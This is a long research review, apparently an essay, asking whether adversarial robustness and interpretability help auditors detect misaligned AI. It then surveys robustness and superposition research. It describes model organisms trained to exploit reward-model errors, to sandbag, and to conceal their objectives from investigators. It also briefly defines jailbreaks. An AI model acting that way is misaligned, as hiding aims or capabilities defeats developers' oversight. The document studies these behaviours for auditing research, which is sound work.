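# Do adversarial robustness and interpretability make AI systems easier to audit for misalignment?

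## What would it mean for an AI system to be easy to audit?

An AI system is misaligned when it has aims or habits that its developers did not intend and would not accept. An alignment audit is a systematic search for such aims and habits in a model that may look well behaved. Auditors have to search because nobody wrote the model's aims down. Developers design a training process, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network (its weights) until the network does its task well. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers can do this without understanding the resulting mechanisms, and almost always do.

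Good behaviour in tests is therefore only partial evidence of good aims. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gives a clear example. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on scores from a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgements of which answers are good. Its researchers made up 52 errors that a reward model might commit, such as giving a high score to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught a Claude model about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47, and it went on to exploit errors outside the 47 as well. A tester who asked such a model only for desserts would pass it, because chocolate is normal in a dessert. But the model would also put chocolate in an omelette, because it doesn't choose ingredients based on what the user would enjoy eating.

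Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model, like this one, that they deliberately trained to have a flaw. Because they know what the flaw is, they can check the auditor's findings against it.

### Two error rates, an auditor and a budget

Auditability is how likely a given auditor, with given access and effort, is to reach the right verdict on a model. Measuring it takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of misaligned models that the auditor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of aligned models that the auditor flags. Neither is much use alone, since an auditor who flags every model has a perfect detection rate.

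Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran an experiment that penalized both errors. Sandbagging is when a model conceals its true capabilities. A red team took five models, trained some to underperform on certain tests, and gave the others harmless but distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by prompting the models and examining their internals, then another 80 in which it could also train them. To win, it had to assign at least 90% credence to sandbagging for every sandbagger and no more than 50% for any harmless model, with evidence that a referee found legible.

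*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) shows how much an auditor's rate of missed problems can depend on the false-alarm rate allowed. The auditor is an AI agent that inspects fine-tuning jobs, in which a customer trains a company's model further on the customer's own data, and gives each job a risk score from 0 to 10. With all its tools, the agent caught 6.2% of the harmful jobs when no false alarms were allowed, 56.2% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 60.1% at 5%. The researchers ran only 100 audits of harmless jobs for each set of tools, so a 1% rate is one false alarm, and the jump from 6.2% to 56.2% depends on that single audit.

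Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is low depends on how rare misaligned models are. Suppose ten models in a thousand are misaligned. An auditor with that false-alarm rate and a 56.2% detection rate would catch five or six of them but also flag about ten of the 990 aligned models, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

Many published success rates come without a false-positive rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and set an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate them. The agent works until it has generated 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. This is useful for comparing tools, but allowing ten guesses makes the detection rate generous, and without clean models the test can't measure how often the agent would wrongly accuse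 one. A better agent or a longer budget might also change the score without any change in the models, so the definition should specify both the agent and the budget.

How easy a system is to audit also depends on the auditor's access to it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels. An auditor with black-box access can choose inputs and see the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output), the gradients (how the output or the error would change if an input, weight or activation changed slightly), and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access is anything in between. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

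*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor needs at least black-box access, because its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that querying is useful, but they raise two objections. The space of possible inputs is far too large to cover, so the auditor sees only what the chosen queries happen to bring out, as in the chocolate omelette example. A developer who knows the tests can also fix the model's answers on them and leave the flaw in place.

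### What an auditor can read inside a model

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation in terms people can understand and check. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises a system's computations in human-understandable terms. Sharkey and colleagues set a stricter standard, which is the one an audit needs. They count something as understanding only if a person can use it to predict the network's behaviour or to reach some other practical goal.

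The basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the model represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. A network usually represents a feature as a direction in its activations. If a layer computes a thousand numbers, those numbers are a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and French text moves that point along the French direction.

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret than if each carried one feature. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the geometry. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. When a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, so reading off one feature also picks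 up traces of others, which is called interference.

Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs. For example, two features can share a single dimension, with one stored as positive values and the other as negative. As long as they rarely occur together, a method that reads positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly. A linear method leaves at least half of the variance of each feature unexplained. So whether a feature is readable depends on the reading method as well as the network.

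Three tools and objects of study come up constantly in audits.

- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It learns the dictionary from unlabelled data, and people then name the entries by looking at the texts that activate them. A good score is not proof that the dictionary matches the network's own features: Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points came close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.
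- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property they have named in advance, for instance deception. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations. The model may still make no use of it. To show use, a researcher has to alter the feature and watch the behaviour change.
- A circuit is the part of a network's computation that suffices to reproduce one behaviour. In 2022 Räuker and colleagues noted that many of the successes with circuits had come from toy models and a great deal of expert labour.

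All three require at least some access to activations or weights.

### Three things called robustness

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, often very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. In *Robustness and Interpretability*, a slide talk by the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Mądry, a classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. After noise too faint to see is added, the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model still behaves correctly on such inputs.

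Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a formula for the worst case:

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model with weights $\theta$ is about an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The attacker may add any change $\delta$ from an allowed set $S$, such as all changes that shift no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on this input, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this maximum over the data $\mathcal{D}$. A model is robust in this sense when the result, $\rho(\theta)$, is small.

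Adversarial training means choosing weights that minimise $\rho(\theta)$. In practice, the attacker changes each training image in several small steps that raise the loss, returning to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it, and the trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on a standard set of small colour photographs. Even a perfect score would show robustness only to the changes in $S$. The slide talk also shows that rotating and shifting a picture is enough to fool a classifier, and robustness to limited pixel changes does not rule that out.

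People also call a chat model adversarially robust when it refuses manipulative prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its safeguards would otherwise block. The attacker may rewrite the whole message instead of making only small changes, and nobody can define the set of allowed attacks as precisely as a limit on pixel changes.

Resistance to elicitation is a model's tendency not to reveal a behaviour or a piece of knowledge when somebody prompts for it. Researchers have had to build it into their model organisms, because otherwise the audits would be too easy. By default, the chocolate model readily revealed that it was pursuing high reward-model scores, and Anthropic trained it not to. Sheshadri and colleagues automated a similar step. One program generates prompts that extract confessions, a language model rewrites the confessions so that they reveal nothing, and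 the researchers train the target on the rewritten versions. They call this adversarial training, which is a fair name because the target is trained on inputs that made it fail, though failing here meant telling an investigator the truth.

Progress on one of these properties need not bring progress on another. An image classifier that labels images correctly despite any faint noise still can't describe its own behavior. A chat model might refuse every request for bomb-making instructions and still describe its own odd habits when asked. A claim that robustness helps auditors is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which inputs the system is robust to.

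### Where the expected connection comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky give an early example in their handbook chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011). They imagine a bank that uses a learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. The algorithm never sees an applicant's race, yet approvals for black applicants keep falling. It may be nearly impossible to find out why if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, whereas an auditor examining a decision tree may be able to discover that it relies on the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas.

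They use cases like this to draw up criteria for any machine that takes over a social function from people: responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility, predictability, and a tendency not to make innocent victims "scream with helpless frustration". They also ask for robustness against manipulation. For example, an airport luggage scanner must not miss a pistol because someone has packed a cleverly chosen shape next to it. They want predictability because it lets people plan around decisions, which is also why courts follow precedent.

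The criteria on the list are separate demands. The mortgage story supports one connection between them, that transparency helps an audit succeed. The chapter does not argue that a system which resists manipulation will be easier to inspect. It also suggests that not all the criteria will carry over to more general systems, because the particular actions of those systems may be unpredictable even when the programmers do everything right.

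The claim that robustness and interpretability support each other came later, from machine learning. Mądry argued that an interpretable model is easier to diagnose when it fails, and that robustness can inform interpretability. His group then reported in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) that robust networks learn features that people can visualise and manipulate directly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked adversarial vulnerability to superposition and predicted that more robust models might be more interpretable. By then Räuker and colleagues, including Stephen Casper, had stated without qualification that the relation holds in both directions, citing several studies for each. Much of that evidence concerned image classifiers, and none of it measured whether an auditor found a hidden aim.

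Put this beside the mortgage story and a tempting chain appears, in which robust models are readable, readable models are auditable, and a fault that an auditor has found is a fault that a developer can fix. It contains three links, and a fourth runs past interpretability altogether:

1. Robustness to interpretability. Does training a network against adversarial inputs make its internals easier to read, and does that hold for language models as well as for image classifiers?
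2. Interpretability to audit success. Do auditors with white-box tools reach the right verdict more often than the same auditors without them?
3. Robustness to audit success. Many of an auditor's own techniques are manipulative, such as forcing the first words of a model's answer. A model that resists a stranger's tricks may resist the auditor's too.
4. Audit to correction. Does a correct finding let developers remove the fault, by retraining, editing, restricting or shutting down the system, and do they have to be able to predict the system's behaviour before they can do so?

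Evidence for one link in the chain is not evidence for the next. Even if two successive links each show a positive correlation, the first and last variables can be uncorrelated or negatively correlated unless both correlations are strong. The most direct test of the chain up to the auditor's verdict would train only one of two copies of a model to be robust against specified inputs, plant the same flaw in both, and give both to the same auditor along with some models with no planted flaw.

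## Why do robust image classifiers look easier to interpret?

Most of the experiments that linked robustness to interpretability in image classifiers date from 2018 to 2021, before the language models that auditors now examine. Mądry's group did much of this work. In this section, "robust" means robust to small changes in pixel values.

The research began with *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which computed the gradient of a classifier's loss, or how much the loss would change if each pixel of a photograph changed slightly. Researchers call an image of this gradient a saliency map. The map looked like static for ordinarily trained networks, but for adversarially trained networks it traced edges and other parts of the object that a person would also pick out. The researchers had only rescaled and clipped the numbers for display, whereas earlier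 work had needed extra processing to produce anything recognisable from an ordinary network.

Tsipras and colleagues then attacked the networks, allowing much larger pixel changes than they had in training. The altered images looked like noisy copies of the original photograph when the network was an ordinary one, but often looked like pictures of another class when it was robust. The researchers called the gradient experiments "only exploratory" but offered an explanation. People don't notice small pixel changes, so a network that has learned to ignore them must be relying on something closer to what people rely on.

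### Robust and non-robust features

The ordinary network may instead have been relying on many weak features, a possibility Tsipras and colleagues illustrated with an artificial dataset. Each example has one strong feature, which agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each barely correlated with the label. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy, so ordinary training favours them. But an attacker can shift every weak feature slightly so that they all point to the wrong label, and the accuracy of averaging them then falls below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. On this dataset, no classifier with 99% accuracy without an attack can exceed 19% under attack.

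Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this into a general definition. For them a feature $f$ is any number that one can compute from an image, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] > 0$$

It is robust if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

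$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both lower the loss.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features by making a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, added a faint perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. When they chose the false labels at random, the new network got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Guessing gets 10%, and normal training gets 95.3%. In a harder version, every dog received the same false label, so anything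 the network learned about visible dogs would lower its test score, but it still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must have contained real information about cats, which is hard to explain if adversarial examples are only glitches.

In the reverse experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier.

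If an ordinary network relies on patterns that people can't see, an accurate map of what it is sensitive to should look like static to them. Adversarial training discourages the network from using those patterns, and the patterns that remain are easier to recognise.

Not every adversarial example fits this account. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the ordinary network uses features more familiar to people than the static suggests, though its saliency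 map is no easier to read.

### Looking at the layer before the output

A saliency map concerns the network's output, whereas Engstrom and colleagues studied its representation, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the class. In an ordinary network, they could alter one photograph almost invisibly until its representation nearly matched that of a completely different photograph. With a robust network, they had to change the picture a great deal to get a close match, and by then it resembled the second photograph. The resemblance appeared even for kinds of object that the network had never seen in training.

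Another test was feature visualisation, which changes an image step by step to raise one chosen number in the representation. The result was usually meaningless on ordinary networks, but on robust networks it showed something recognisable, such as stripes. The same concept appeared whether the starting image was noise or a photograph, and it was also present in the test photographs that gave that number its highest values.

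Adding constraints, such as jittering the image while it is being generated, can make the pictures from an ordinary network prettier. But the constraints contain assumptions about what images should look like, so it is hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network. Robust networks gave clear pictures without these constraints, which makes their pictures better evidence. However, the claim that these pictures are recognisable rests mostly on visual inspection.

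### Why a linear classifier's gradient resembles its input

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, worked out a case where the connection is exact. Take a classifier that computes a score $w\cdot x$ and answers according to its sign. Its decision boundary is the line, or in higher dimensions the plane, where the score is zero, and it passes through the origin. The smallest change that flips the answer moves $x$ straight to that boundary, so the length of that change measures robustness at $x$:

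$$d(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}$$

Etmann and colleagues measure how much a saliency map resembles its image by the alignment between the input and the gradient $g$ of the score:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x\cdot g|}{\|g\|}$$

This classifier's gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the two formulas are the same. With $w=(3,4)$ and $x=(2,1)$, the score is $3\times 2+4\times 1=10$ and the length of $w$ is 5, so the distance and the alignment are both $10/5=2$. The nearest point on the boundary is $(0.8,-0.6)$, where the score is $2.4-2.4=0$.

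Both quantities also equal the length of $x$ times the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$ (ignoring its sign). Since the data fix the length of $x$, the only way to make this classifier more robust at $x$ is to turn $w$ towards $x$. The limit is $\sqrt{5}\approx 2.24$, reached when they point the same way. If $x$ is a photograph, a gradient pointing the same way is a copy of the photograph. So the geometry of this classifier makes its saliency map look more like the picture as it becomes more robust.

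The equality fails when the classifier has a constant term. If we add 5 to the score above, the distance to the boundary becomes $15/5=3$ while the alignment stays at 2. In many image networks, each class score is a linear function plus a constant within a small region of inputs, and both change when the input crosses into the next region. The gap between distance and alignment therefore varies from image to image. Having more than two classes adds a second gap, because the distance depends on the difference between the winning class's score and its closest rival's, whereas the usual saliency map shows only the gradient of the winning class's score.

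Etmann and colleagues tested how well the relation holds in networks they trained to varying levels of robustness. They did this by penalising large gradients, so their result doesn't depend on adversarial training. The median alignment between saliency maps and images rose with the median robustness, both on handwritten digits (where it levelled off) and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For individual images, alignment and robustness were well correlated on a digit network but showed no visible correlation on the ImageNet networks. A more robust photograph classifier therefore has saliency maps that resemble their images more on average, but the robustness of its answer on one photograph is almost no help in predicting whether that photograph's map will be clear.

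Alignment is also only a proxy for interpretability, as Etmann and colleagues point out. In a picture of a digit, the black background pixels have the value zero, so they add nothing to $x\cdot g$, even if the network relies on a stroke being absent there. The measure is highest when the map reproduces the entire photograph, background included, but a person could not learn from such a map which part of the photograph mattered.

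More robustness does not always give better gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares a network's gradients with the change that would make an image more probable under the distribution of real images. On CIFAR-10, the similarity between the two rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. This happened with all three methods of making the networks robust.

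### Does training for readable gradients make a network robust?

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the reverse, whether making a network more interpretable also makes it more robust. They took saliency maps from an adversarially trained network, smoothed them by averaging over 50 noisy copies of each image, and set small values to zero. Then they trained a new network on ordinary images while also encouraging its gradients to be small and to point in the same direction as these maps.

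Small gradients protect a network whether or not anyone can read them, because a small change in the input then has little effect. The comparisons therefore include one network trained only to have small gradients and another trained to match maps whose pixels the researchers had randomly shuffled. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 are given below in per cent. The first attack limits the total size of the change, and the second limits the change to each pixel to 4 steps out of 255.

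| Training | No attack | Limit on total change | Limit on each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 11.8 | 0.7 |
| Matching shuffled maps | 85.7 | 58.2 | 29.2 |
| Small gradients only | 85.4 | 59.0 | 32.3 |
| Matching readable maps | 85.7 | 63.7 | 46.6 |
| Adversarial training | 90.3 | 75.1 | 59.4 |

Matching readable maps raised accuracy under the first attack by 52 points over ordinary training, but matching shuffled maps raised it by 46, so most of the gain can't be due to readability. Under the second attack, readable maps did better than shuffled ones by 17 points. Some of that difference may come from tuning, because the researchers chose the training settings using unshuffled maps and reused those settings for the shuffled ones.

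The larger difficulty is that the readable maps came from a network that was already robust, so the new network may have been copying its robustness along with its readability. Maps from an ordinary network, smoothed in the same way, gave only 53.8% under the first attack, less than the shuffled maps did. Noack and colleagues reply that smoothing the robust network's maps, which makes them easier to read, improved the result under the second attack from 39.9% to 46.6%, which they would not expect from copying alone. This is some evidence that readability contributes to robustness, but it does not come close to showing that interpretable networks are robust in general. The method also needs an adversarially trained network to begin with.

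### Is a sensible-looking gradient a faithful explanation?

A gradient accurately measures the effect of a very small change to one image, but people tend to read more into it. Suppose a classifier's score for "cow" rises with the amount of grass but levels off once a quarter of the picture is green. In a photograph that is half grass, slightly more or less grass makes no difference, so the gradient with respect to the amount of grass is zero, and a map of the gradient may show a neat outline of the cow. The map is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the classifier ignores grass, because removing all the grass would lower the score.

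Ilyas and colleagues object more generally that no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on non-robust features. Cleaning up the visualization afterwards hides some of what the model uses. Adversarial training does better because it changes the network rather than the visualization.

Training for robustness changes the network, however. If an auditor has to examine an ordinary classifier that is already in use, training a robust one and examining that instead doesn't help, because the two may rely on different features. The robust one is also usually less accurate. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) reports an accuracy of 74.0% for an ordinary ImageNet classifier and 61.2% for a robust one of the same design. A developer would have to accept the lower accuracy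 before the audit could benefit.

### Did the clearer pictures help anyone find a fault?

One way to find out is to plant a fault and see whether people can discover it, as Anthropic later did with its chocolate-loving model. Stephen Casper and co-authors built a benchmark that does this for image classifiers in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Human subjects look for planted faults using images that interpretability tools generate. Because the benchmark compares these tools rather than robust and ordinary networks, even a high success rate for one tool wouldn't show whether adversarial training makes a fault easier to find.

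Wong and colleagues looked for faults that classifiers already had. The last layer of a typical ImageNet classifier adds up 2,048 weighted features for each class, too many to inspect. They replaced it with a sparse layer, which uses about 20 features per class and gives the rest a weight of zero, and accuracy fell slightly. Then they showed people five of the features behind one class, without naming the class, and asked which of three photographs the network would match to it most strongly. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. People chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original one.

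This is a better test than judging whether a picture looks sensible, because people had to predict what the network would do. The method also revealed a real fault in a text classifier that flags toxic comments. Its developers had retrained it because an earlier version treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Using a sparse last layer, Wong and colleagues could see that the retrained classifier treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. When they added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse version had caught, it classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic. The retrained classifier with its original, full last layer did the same for 62.2% of the altered comments, so the sparse layer had not introduced the fault.

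Robustness was secondary in this result. The sparse and full layers used the same underlying features, so the improvement came from having fewer of them to read. But Wong and colleagues took the feature pictures in their main text from adversarially trained networks, because pictures from ordinary networks are often hard to make out.

Their accuracy figures also compare robust and ordinary networks, and the ordinary one does better. With a sparse layer, the ordinary ImageNet network scored 72.2%, and 69.8% when it could use only its ten most heavily weighted features. Under the same limit, the robust network fell from 60.0% to 45.8%. Someone who inspected ten features of each would probably find the robust network's pictures clearer, but those features would account for less of what that network does.

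## Are robust language models easier to interpret?

Much of the evidence that robust image classifiers are easier to interpret consists of pictures that people found easier to recognise. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, so a map of its sensitivity to those numbers isn't a picture people can recognise, however robust the model is. If robustness makes language models easier to interpret, the difference has to be in their features and circuits.

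The main reason to expect robust models to be easier to interpret is superposition, the overlap between a network's features. This overlap makes the features harder to read and may also make the network easier to attack. If so, training that reduced it would help with both problems. But superposition is only one of five explanations of adversarial examples that Bereska listed in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). Another is reliance on non-robust features, and Bereska noted that more than one explanation could be true.

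### How overlapping features let small changes add up

Suppose a layer represents each feature $i$ as a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and the current input contains that feature with strength $a_i$. The layer's activations $h$ are the sum of all the $a_i v_i$. A later layer can read off feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$, which gives

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

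The term $a_j$ is the correct reading, and the sum is interference. On an ordinary input most of the $a_i$ are zero, so the interference stays small and the network can learn to subtract a constant that cancels it.

An attacker can choose an unusual input that contains small amounts of many features. Suppose the direction for French text overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 50 other features. An ordinary English sentence might contain two of those features at full strength, which makes the reading for French 0.2 when it should be 0. The network can remove this error by subtracting 0.3 and treating anything negative as zero. But if an attacker adds 0.14 of each of the 50 features, the reading rises by $50\times 0.14\times 0.1 = 0.7$, and the network detects French that isn't there. The total length of this change is about 1, the same as adding one of the features at full strength, which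 would have raised the reading by only 0.1.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that an attacker can do this at every layer, because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next. They also argue informally that adversarial training should reduce the overlap. Ordinary training only has to keep interference low on average, and the average is low anyway when features rarely occur together. Adversarial training uses the inputs on which interference is worst. A network can do better on those inputs by spreading its features further apart or representing fewer of them, and either change would reduce interference for a person trying to read the features.

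### Toy models in which researchers can see every overlap

*Toy Models of Superposition* introduced a network small enough for researchers to measure the overlaps exactly. Gorton and Lewis, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, used a version in which the input $x$ is a list of 100 features, most of them usually zero. A matrix $W$ compresses the list to 20 numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

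$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Training makes the output $x'$ as close as possible to $x$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the constants in $b$ cancel small interference. Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, so $W^{\top}W$ contains the overlap between every pair of features. A column has a length of about 1 if the model represents that feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the squared entries of $W$ is therefore roughly the number of features represented, and dividing it by 20 gives the number of features per dimension.

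Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these models, making the features rarer from one model to the next because rare features are easier to pack together. They attacked each model with input changes a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the models arranged their features in opposite pairs. Plausibly, the dip occurs because a feature in such a pair pushes its partner's reading below zero, where ReLU removes the error, but they leave the question open.

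Making features rarer also changes the data, so this experiment alone can't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis avoided this problem by running the reverse experiment. They trained new models on the same data with attacked inputs mixed in, and these models represented fewer features per dimension. In the pair of models they examined most closely, the average overlap was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. The robust models were often less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so how the features are arranged seems to matter as well as how many there are.

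Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps to predict the attacks themselves. Their toy network receives pieces of evidence for several classes and has to name the class with the most. A matrix $W_e$ first squeezes the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and the network then reads each class $c$ from a direction $w_c$. The most efficient way to change its answer from class $j$ to class $k$ is to alter the input in proportion to

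$$W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

This changes the evidence for classes unrelated to $j$ or $k$, by an amount that depends on how their directions overlap with $w_k - w_j$. A standard attack algorithm found changes in almost the same direction as the formula's, with a cosine similarity (1 would be the same direction) of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave the classes perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

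The overlaps predicted the effects of attacks less accurately in real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and compared each attack's effect on the uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but that a network can be vulnerable without it. They leave the effect of adversarial training on the overlaps to future work.

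Gorton and Lewis looked for evidence on this in a real network, the common image classifier ResNet-18, using versions that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to withstand attacks of different sizes. Since nobody knows the true features of such a network, they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its activations. With the same number of features active at once, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but reconstruction error is an indirect measure. They also couldn't change superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they couldn't test whether it was causing the network's vulnerability to attacks.

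### Does adversarial training remove features or add them?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same toy model to find out which features a robust model drops. Of the 100 features, 30 were "robust", with values multiplied by 6, and 70 were "non-robust", with values multiplied by 0.2. After adversarial training, the model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested. The ordinary model dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels, so the non-robust features' small values alone don't explain the result.

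The design makes this outcome less surprising. The attacker could change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, or about 1 or slightly more, while a non-robust feature could never exceed 0.2. An attacker could erase many of these features at once, so a model gains little from representing them. In a real classifier, a feature is non-robust because a small change can reverse its relationship with the label, and such a feature need not have small values. Elimadi calls the planted non-robust features an approximation. The four sparsity levels also came from the range in which robust models consistently dropped more features than ordinary ones. Outside that range, both models either dropped most features or kept them all.

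Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also add features. They trained an SAE on a layer and calculated the share $p_i$ of its total activation that came from each feature $i$. From these shares they computed an effective number of features:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as four, but if one has 97% and the others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons in the layer gives a measure of superposition. In toy models with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the true value.

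Adversarial training does not always lower $F$, which suggests that superposition is not the whole cause of vulnerability. In small image classifiers, the direction of the effect depended on how hard the task was for a network of that size. With two classes, the number of effective features as much as doubled, while with ten it fell by up to 60%. Networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task, whereas those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues call these regimes scarcity, where a network lacks room and has to prune features, and abundance, where it has room to add features that defend it.

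This may explain why the ResNet-18 results differ. Gorton and Lewis's networks had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and appeared to have less superposition when they were robust. Bereska and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and adversarial training cut the features in its early layers by up to half but increased those in its deep layers up to fourfold. However, the two groups also measured superposition differently, so task difficulty may not be the only reason. Some results also don't fit the two regimes, since in several networks mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

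In the abundance regime, robust networks have more features, which is a problem for the argument that they are easier to interpret because their features overlap less. If these networks are still easier to interpret, something else must explain it. Bereska and colleagues suggest that such a network might replace shortcuts with richer features closer to the ones people use, or that robustness might help interpretability only under scarcity. They didn't measure interpretability, so they can't say which. Their adversarial training experiments also didn't include language models.

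### A controlled comparison on GPT-2

In 2024, Bereska proposed reverse-engineering a standard and a robust model side by side. Elimadi did this in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) with GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

Both versions started from OpenAI's finished model and trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. The ordinary version kept learning to predict the next token. For the robust version, half of the loss came from an attacked copy of the same text. The attack changed each token's embedding, the list of 768 numbers that represents the token as it enters the model, by up to 10% of a typical embedding's length. This is the closest equivalent to adding faint noise to a photograph. Nobody could type such an input, because the altered numbers generally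 don't correspond to any token.

Elimadi had to guard against false robustness. An earlier model, trained against a one-step attack, had a loss of 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under a ten-step one. Elimadi therefore trained the later models against ten-step attacks and included a robust model in the comparison only if its loss was nearly the same under one-step and ten-step attacks. Four of the six robust versions qualified. In the one Elimadi chose for the main comparison, the ten-step attack raised the loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 in the ordinary version.

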